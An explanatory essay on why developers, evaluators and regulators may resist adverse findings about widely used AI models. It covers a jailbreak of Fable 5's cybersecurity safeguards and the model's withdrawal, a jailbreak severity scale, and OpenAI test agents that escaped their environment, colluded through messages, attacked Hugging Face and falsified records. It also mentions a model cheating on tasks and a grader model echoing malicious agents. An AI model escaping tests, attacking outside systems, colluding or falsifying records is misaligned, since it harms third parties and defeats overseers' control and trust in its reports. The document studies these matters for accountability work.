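# Pressure against adverse findings about widely deployed AI models

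## Why one test result can apply to every copy of a model

A small number of companies train the AI models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a single model may serve hundreds of millions of people. A developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. Developers, contractors, academics and government institutes test models before and after release, and anyone who does this work is an evaluator. Their tests and investigations occasionally produce an adverse finding, which is a result that counts against keeping the model in use as it is. For example, the model might help a persistent user plan a cyberattack or encourage delusions in people who are unwell.

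Acting on an adverse finding can mean taking the product away from everyone who uses it because of a test that might be wrong. Developers, evaluators and regulators therefore have reasons to avoid running the test, reporting the result or acting on it. Similar reasons exist outside AI, for instance when factories pay for their own pollution audits, or when every aircraft of one type has the same fault. An AI model is more like the aircraft than the factory because its copies are identical.

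### What the copies share

Training sets the values of a model's parameters, also called weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. When training ends, the developer saves the list as a file and loads that file onto as many machines as it needs. Nobody has to repeat the training for each new deployment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, whereas every new human expert needs an education. Because deployments of one model use the same weights, they may also have the same weaknesses.

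Two people who type the same question can still get different answers, because the software usually picks words with some randomness and a business customer may have added its own instructions. So a flaw in the parameters is best thought of as a tendency. If a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations of a certain kind, every copy of that version, run in the same way, will do so at about the same rate.

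*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents running on the same model attempted the same missions. One failed 39.4% of them and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed about 14.6% of the missions. Both failed 36.3%, so when one failed a mission, the other nearly always did too. Some of this overlap arose because some missions were hard for any agent, and agents on models from different vendors also tended to fail together, though less strongly. The pattern held even when the agents never saw each other's work.

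Product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, which are errors in making one item or a few, from design defects, which are in the plan itself. With a design defect, "all products of the same type have the same defect," according to Justia's *Design Defects Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims*. A flaw that comes out of training has features of both. Geistfeld explains in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that American law's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the design, and therefore from what the manufacturer intended. A trained flaw may well depart from what the developer intended, but its presence in every copy is what matters when deciding what to do about it.

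In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). European law goes further for life-sustaining medical devices. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that a court may find a device defective without proof about that particular unit if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

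A badly configured server is AI's equivalent of a faulty single unit. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's model family, complained of poor answers. InfoQ (2025) attributes these to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, which degraded output intermittently. An evaluator whose requests reached a badly configured server during that period would have seen a real problem but been wrong to blame the model. Someone should reproduce a result on another copy before anyone treats it as true of every copy.

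### Flaws in the model and flaws in the safeguards

Most users reach a model through several safeguards, or protections against harmful use. A developer can train a safeguard into the model or place it around the model, such as by filtering requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show why the layers matter. Both are the same underlying model. For Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and inferred that Fable 5 would score about the same. It could not make that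 inference about hacking. In the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the models, Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

How many products an adverse finding applies to therefore depends on where the flaw is. A tendency to deceive is in the model's parameters, so it will be present in every product that uses them. A gap in a filter affects only the products behind that filter, and the developer can close it without changing the model. Trained refusals are also safeguards, but they are part of the parameters, so a prompt that defeats them on one copy will tend to defeat them on all.

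### Patch, restrict, roll back, withdraw

The mildest response is a patch. For a filter, this may mean new rules or a retrained classifier. For the model itself, it means further training, which produces a new version that somebody has to test again. This training may also fix less than it appears to. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment Corrections*, an incident-response plan that draws on cybersecurity practice, that the common method of training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

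A restriction leaves the model running but limits who can use it or what they can use it for. The developer can block certain users, cap the number of requests per hour, switch off web browsing, or forbid use in high-stakes settings. A rollback replaces the deployed version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to its model GPT-4o. It works only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. Withdrawal ends all access, temporarily or permanently.

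O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown, because a needless output filter annoys some users, while a needless shutdown breaks applications that other companies have built and could cost lives in some industries. They also point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Little depended on either model by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once a great deal depends on it.

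### Models that nobody can recall

All four responses assume that the developer controls the machines. Some developers give up that control on purpose by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o but had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers.

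In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the open model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, 404 Media reported, several people had downloaded the model and put it back online.

Patching is not much easier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter, and a small amount of further training can undo trained refusals. Developers therefore face the hard decision before release. The Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last.

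Open weights make flaws easier to discover, because anybody can test the model and publish what they find without asking the developer for access. The developer also has less power to suppress an adverse finding or act on it.

### How much evidence justifies a withdrawal

Where withdrawal is possible, somebody has to decide when a test result is good enough. Some simple arithmetic helps.

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a certain serious flaw. A test detects the flaw in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are flawed, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 15% of the 585 models that test positive have the flaw. If those 585 models then take a second, independent test of the same quality, it flags 81 of the 90 flawed models and about 25 of the 495 sound ones. A model that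 tests positive both times therefore has about a 77% chance of having the flaw.

Two tests are independent if a false alarm on the first makes a false alarm on the second no more likely. Running the same test on another copy doesn't qualify, because whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause another. If half of the false alarms recur, two positive results give only about a 25% chance that the finding is true. Evaluators who use AI models to grade other models have a related problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, so graders from two companies may make the same mistakes.

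Next come the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is real, *H* the harm it would do if the model stays in use, and *C* the cost of withdrawal. Let *s* be the share of the harm that falls on whoever is deciding. Keeping the model has an expected cost of *p × s × H*, and withdrawing it costs *C* for certain. Withdrawal is the cheaper choice when

*p > C / (s × H)*.

Suppose a model causes a harm of 1,000 and withdrawing it costs 100, both in the same unit. Society, meaning everyone affected taken together, bears all of the harm. Assume the developer bears a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the full cost of withdrawal.

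| Who decides | Harm borne | Withdrawal cost | Withdraws above | One positive test (15%) | Two independent positives (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Developer | 200 | 100 | 50% | Keep | Withdraw |
| Society, with a fallback model | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Developer, with a fallback model | 200 | 20 | 10% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

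After one positive test, keeping the model has an expected cost of about 154 to society but only about 31 to the developer. When the probability that the model is flawed is between 10% and 50%, society is better off if the model is withdrawn and the developer is better off keeping it, even if everyone at the company is honest. A fallback model, meaning an older or simpler one that can take over, cuts the withdrawal cost to 20 and the developer's threshold for withdrawal to 10%. That threshold is still five times society's, but one positive test is now enough to meet it.

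The fivefold gap depends on these invented numbers. If users bore half of the withdrawal cost, the developer's threshold would be 25%. If the developer bore all of the harm as well as all of the cost, the gap would close. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) argues more generally that a regulator with unlimited power to penalise could make a firm gather the amount of information about its product that is best for society. Real penalties have limits, if only because companies can go bankrupt.

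In this calculation, an AI model with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need a special standard of proof, because ten times as many users means ten times the harm and ten times the withdrawal cost, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Scale matters when harm and cost grow at different rates. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to deepen as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses. If the harm grows tenfold, to 10,000, while the withdrawal cost grows twentyfold, to 2,000, society's threshold is 20% and the developer's is 100%, so no amount of evidence would persuade the developer. A flaw that made every copy fail on the same day could lower both thresholds, since simultaneous failures are harder to absorb than scattered ones.

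### Why a developer might prefer not to test

In this model, a free test never hurts the developer if the result stays private, because the developer can always ignore it. This is an instance of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces a forerunner of the argument to 1931. With no test, the developer's expected loss is 1% of 200, or 2. One private test doesn't change this, because 15% is below the developer's threshold for withdrawing the model. Two independent private tests reduce the loss to about 1.4, because the developer withdraws the model in the rare cases when both are positive.

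Now suppose the result is binding, and a regulator forces a withdrawal after any positive test. The developer has a 5.85% chance of losing 100, mostly because of false alarms, plus a small risk from flaws that the test misses. Its expected loss rises from 2 without the test to about 6 with it, so it has a reason to avoid the test. But society is better off with the test, because its expected loss falls from 10 to under 7. A fallback model removes this conflict, because it reduces the developer's expected loss under the same rule to about 1.4, which is less than the loss without a test.

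Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a milder version of this result for products in general. Firms that must publish what they learn about risks investigate less than firms that may keep quiet. In their model, bad news only lowers demand and nobody orders the product off the market, so information never has negative value to the firm. Still, mandatory disclosure can reduce testing so much that voluntary disclosure leaves society better off. The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm however careful it was.

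A leak can have the same effect as a binding rule. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts how four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Competition can also discourage disclosure. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. A warning helps defenders, but it also gives a competitor evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable lead have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. This result is still theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about an earlier model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

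Good's theorem also assumes that decision-makers are coherent, and people often aren't. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which one person divides money with another. Participants used uncertainty about the effects as an excuse for selfish choices. A manager who would feel obliged to act on a bad result may avoid even a free and private test.

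### Telling caution from pressure

Some requests for more evidence are justified. After a single positive test, withdrawing the model at once costs society 100. Running a second independent test, and withdrawing only if it is also positive, has an expected cost of about 34, plus any harm that occurs in the meantime. If the expected harm during the wait is below about 66, waiting is better for society too, so a responsible developer and a self-interested one would both ask for the second test.

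A developer's conduct is more informative than its words. A cautious developer orders the second test promptly, lets someone else design it, restricts the model while the test runs, and states in advance what result would be enough. A developer under pressure asks for more evidence without saying how much, or demands stronger evidence after the result arrives. The difference is clearest when the evidence is middling, such as the 25% that two overlapping tests give, and society should withdraw the model but the developer would rather not.

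When a US government directive led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak should not be cause to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that other public models could find the same software flaws. The second point is legitimate, because withdrawing a model prevents less harm if the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic had the most money at stake, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

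The developer can lose revenue during the outage and customers who move to a competitor and may not return. It can also face damage to its reputation and claims under service contracts. An outside evaluator can lose the next contract or its access to the next model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes subtler forms of influence, in which companies fund and promote selected researchers and publish selectively. An evaluator is independent when the tested party does not control who pays it, who selects it, what access it gets, what it may examine or what it may publish. A regulator that orders a withdrawal takes the blame for the disruption immediately, while the harm it prevented goes unseen. If it let the model through earlier, it must also admit a mistake. It often relies on the developer for evidence too, so a quarrel could leave it knowing less about the next model.

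## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Nobody disputes that the jailbreak worked, but people disagreed about how much harm it could do and whether that justified taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

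### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the date several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon's researchers were already testing Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic when the researchers found the jailbreak, and that the news reached the government almost by chance. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day, adding that other developers' models also had worrying hacking abilities. At least five other companies called officials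 that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Officials spent much of Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers the rules on what US companies may send abroad. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

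Talks in Washington stalled the following Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

### What the jailbreak obtained

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report describes how researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

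Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review the report. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her description of the test material, which was partly open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and partly new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. The researchers did several of the later steps by hand.

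Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

The tests used known and planted flaws, which limits what they can show. Mythos-class models are dangerous mainly because they can find flaws that other tools miss and combine them into complete attacks, and Amazon's researchers did not show the jailbroken model doing either. Weaker models also succeeded on known and planted flaws, but that doesn't prove the technique would have got nothing more out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The most direct check would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

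### How serious was it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the government's case publicly. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious.

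Sacks's argument has some merit. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and its case for selling Fable 5 rested on the safeguards. If one team could find a gap within days, others might find larger ones. However, Sacks assumes that a gap in the safeguards gives access to everything they block, when a jailbreak can get one kind of request past a filter that still blocks others.

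Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have spent hours asking for a withdrawal while showing the company little evidence. More seriously, sources told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic denied the White House had told it about the suspicion. Proof of such use would have made the government's case much stronger.

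Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. Its premise that every model can be jailbroken is sound. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But an administration official told Axios that the government's concern was with models at or above the level of Mythos, so the standard would have halted only the strongest releases. It is doubtful that the government meant to apply it evenly to those, since *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that it had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

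More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had enabled only the kind of code review that defenders do every day. Some signatories worked at Google, which competes with Anthropic, so they weren't simply defending their employer's product. But many of the signatories do work that such models make easier, so they had an interest in getting Fable 5 back.

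They also had little direct evidence. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so the hundred signatures are not independent assessments of it. Anthropic had selected her and given her the report, which makes her less independent, although another evaluator with the report could check her technical claims. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have inflamed the dispute.

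Some of the order's critics favour regulation. The security group AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate AI companies but wants a transparent process. A supporter of AI oversight complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no rules described how the government could turn off such a model. The legal basis was also uncertain because users receive a model's answers but never the model itself, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

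In the earlier calculation, the probability that the flaw was real was close to 100%, so the dispute was about how much harm withdrawal would prevent. If a user can get the same help from GPT-5.5, that harm is close to zero, and even certainty about the flaw would not justify a shutdown. On the published evidence, a weak finding triggered a disruptive withdrawal. A pause of a day or two to test the technique on harder code would have been easier to defend.

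The jailbreak also explains only the part of the order that covered Fable 5. Mythos 5 never had Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, so a way around the filter revealed nothing new about Mythos 5. A separate dispute over access to Mythos is a better explanation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One of the added organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

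### Who had reasons to speak or keep quiet

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It could also gain from a shutdown, because it builds competing models. Its government customers may value a supplier that tells them bad news. These interests conflict, and the public record doesn't show which of them mattered. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, staying silent would have been harder. According to Herrera and Nolan, it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

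Amazon's finding became known despite its large investment in Anthropic. But Amazon is unusual among evaluators, because its chief executive can telephone the Treasury Secretary and Anthropic needs Amazon's data centres. A small testing firm that found the same flaw would have had less access to officials and more to fear from losing a client.

In the weeks before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it relied on monitoring to catch what got through. Its release standard therefore allowed for a finding like Amazon's. The US government, which had taken part in the testing, applied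 a stricter standard three days after the release.

This history counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company did not start demanding stronger evidence after an unwelcome result. Its response on June 12 looks worse. By the officials' account, it turned down even a pause, when it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. A company in that position would be tempted to call any finding minor, though in this case later tests supported Anthropic.

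Fear of blame for the disruption probably did little to deter officials, because the administration's relations with Anthropic had already broken down. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, officials did face pressure against a long ban, because it could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry.

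### The repair

Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore partly right that a fix would make the model worse for defenders, but Anthropic gave no figure for the extra refusals, so its customers cannot weigh them against the 99%.

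That percentage applies to one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objects that the filter doesn't remove the model's underlying ability or stop undiscovered jailbreaks. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests had shown could identify the same vulnerabilities, so someone who tries Amazon's technique may get much the same list of flaws from the older model. The filter prevents harm only if the technique could have gotten more from Fable 5 than Amazon's report showed.

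The other assessor of the repair was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old ones, the case for the shutdown looks even weaker. CAISI has one advantage over a contractor because Anthropic doesn't pay it. But it belongs to the department that issued the order, and both the department and Anthropic had an interest in ending the dispute.

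### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a given response. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

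A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results. Applied to the Amazon finding, they come out roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts at dangerous tasks | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
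| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Middling, because the technique was simple but some steps were manual |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or nearly obvious | Low if Amazon's secrecy counts, high once the press described it |

The finding scores zero for capability gain, which under the draft rules makes it CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. If a scorer gave it even one point for capability gain, those scores would count, and by mid-June they were not low. The rating therefore depends heavily on one judgement about what other models can do.

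The draft also sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is low-risk. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block it. The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report appears to be high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the whole finding as routine defensive work. A jailbreak can therefore defeat a safeguard that the developer considers important and still get the lowest severity score, because other models would have given the same help.

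Scorers may set the final level above the calculated one, but not below it. They might raise it if a single output is very dangerous, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak combines with others. If Moussouris had been right that the Amazon flaw was unfixable, scorers would have had a reason to consider a higher level.

### Whether developers should set the measure

The scale could make reporting safer. A researcher who expects every jailbreak to lead to a shutdown may not report a minor one, whereas a graded response lets people report small problems as small. The scale could also help officials, who in June had to choose between accepting Anthropic's word and overruling the company. With an agreed score, they could have asked for a fix by a certain date and defended that decision later. Anthropic also commits in advance to start putting preliminary mitigations in place as soon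 as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, though it does not promise to withdraw the model.

The main weakness is the baseline, because capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

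That is reasonable for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair, but less so when the baseline rises because developers keep releasing stronger models. Suppose four companies each sell a model that a jailbreak can turn into an expert hacker. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing while the other three remain on sale. Because each jailbreak is scored separately, all four get zero for capability gain, even though withdrawing all four models would prevent a great deal of harm.

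Resilient Cyber argues that if the companies whose models are under test maintain the scale, they will face the same doubts as software vendors who score their own flaws. The newsletter's author would prefer that an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, maintain it, and discloses being a founding member of OWASP's competing project. The article also cites CVSS as a warning. The US government used CVSS for years to set repair deadlines and has now replaced it for that purpose. CVSS scores did not account for whether attackers were using a flaw or what it exposed. Anthropic's criteria have a similar gap, since the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot.

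In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This spreads control of the scale across more companies, but the scale would still grade those companies' own models.

The ownership matters less if outsiders can repeat the comparison. In June, Anthropic named the weaker models, and most were publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could have checked the score of zero. If a comparison used restricted models or secret test material, outsiders could not check the score and would have to trust the company that produced it.

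### Will the next finder report?

Anthropic now has a programme for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should make it easier to report jailbreaks to Anthropic. The company has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but it sorts the reports first, so its judgement of what is significant will influence what officials hear. It has also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, which would make them less dependent on that judgement.

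The shutdown's effect on finders probably depends on their relationship to the developer. Those who use the model, invest in it or work with its developer have learned that a report to the government can take the product away from everyone. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", one engineer told Herrera and Nolan, and others regretted never having had the chance to use Fable 5. Competitors, meanwhile, have seen that a phone call might take a rival's best model off the market for more than two weeks. While Fable 5 was away, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 held some of its benchmark positions by default, according to Tom's Hardware. The government may therefore hear less from a developer's users, investors and partners and more from its rivals, and it would need a quick way to check the rivals' claims.

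Developers also produce adverse findings, because they test their own models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. The officials' account suggests instead that a developer can avoid an order by pausing or repairing a model early. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. It is unclear whether the events of June influenced that decision, but a delay before release is much easier to accept than a withdrawal.

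## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

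Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack. OpenAI then asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

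About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigation could therefore have produced an adverse finding about a widely used product, as well as about how OpenAI supervises its tests. Its ability to do so depended largely on the terms of the work, which the investigators describe in detail.

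### Who chose the investigators, and who paid

OpenAI chose the investigators. A developer that does this can pick lenient ones, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. METR was not an obviously lenient choice, because METR (2026) had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same setup.

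Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the second risk was real. METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and they worried that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote doesn't list those judgement calls, so readers cannot tell how much the worry changed the text.

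METR took no payment from OpenAI. An evaluator that is paid by the company it evaluates may leave out findings that would lose it the next contract. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, points out that this policy is expensive because METR has to compete with those companies for staff. Few evaluators could copy it. METR's *Updates* report that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

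The investigators accepted free computing credits from OpenAI and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Credits are a weaker incentive than cash because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with them. But they give the developer some control over the work, because the developer decides how fast the evaluator can use its models. OpenAI raised this speed limit tenfold by the last visit and switched off filters that had interfered with the analysis. Nothing suggests that it used the credits to hold back a finding.

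The investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read the agents' records. They had more than a thousand transcripts, many longer than a shelf of books, and could not have read them unaided in the time available. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. They noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. If this led to errors in their account of the agents' motives, those errors probably make the agents look better than they were. The investigators also suspect that the model exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

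### Six days and three sets of records

OpenAI originally offered the investigators about two days on its premises. A short visit can prevent any finding that takes longer to reach, and a developer that chooses which records investigators see can prevent many more. OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed their conclusions.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Share of relevant activity | State of the investigation |
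|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Not yet measured | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but doubts about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified records |

A transcript records what one agent thought and did. To measure how complete their set of transcripts was, the investigators drew random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Using the 285 transcripts, they matched only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and matched roughly 30%. In the final set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six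 more.

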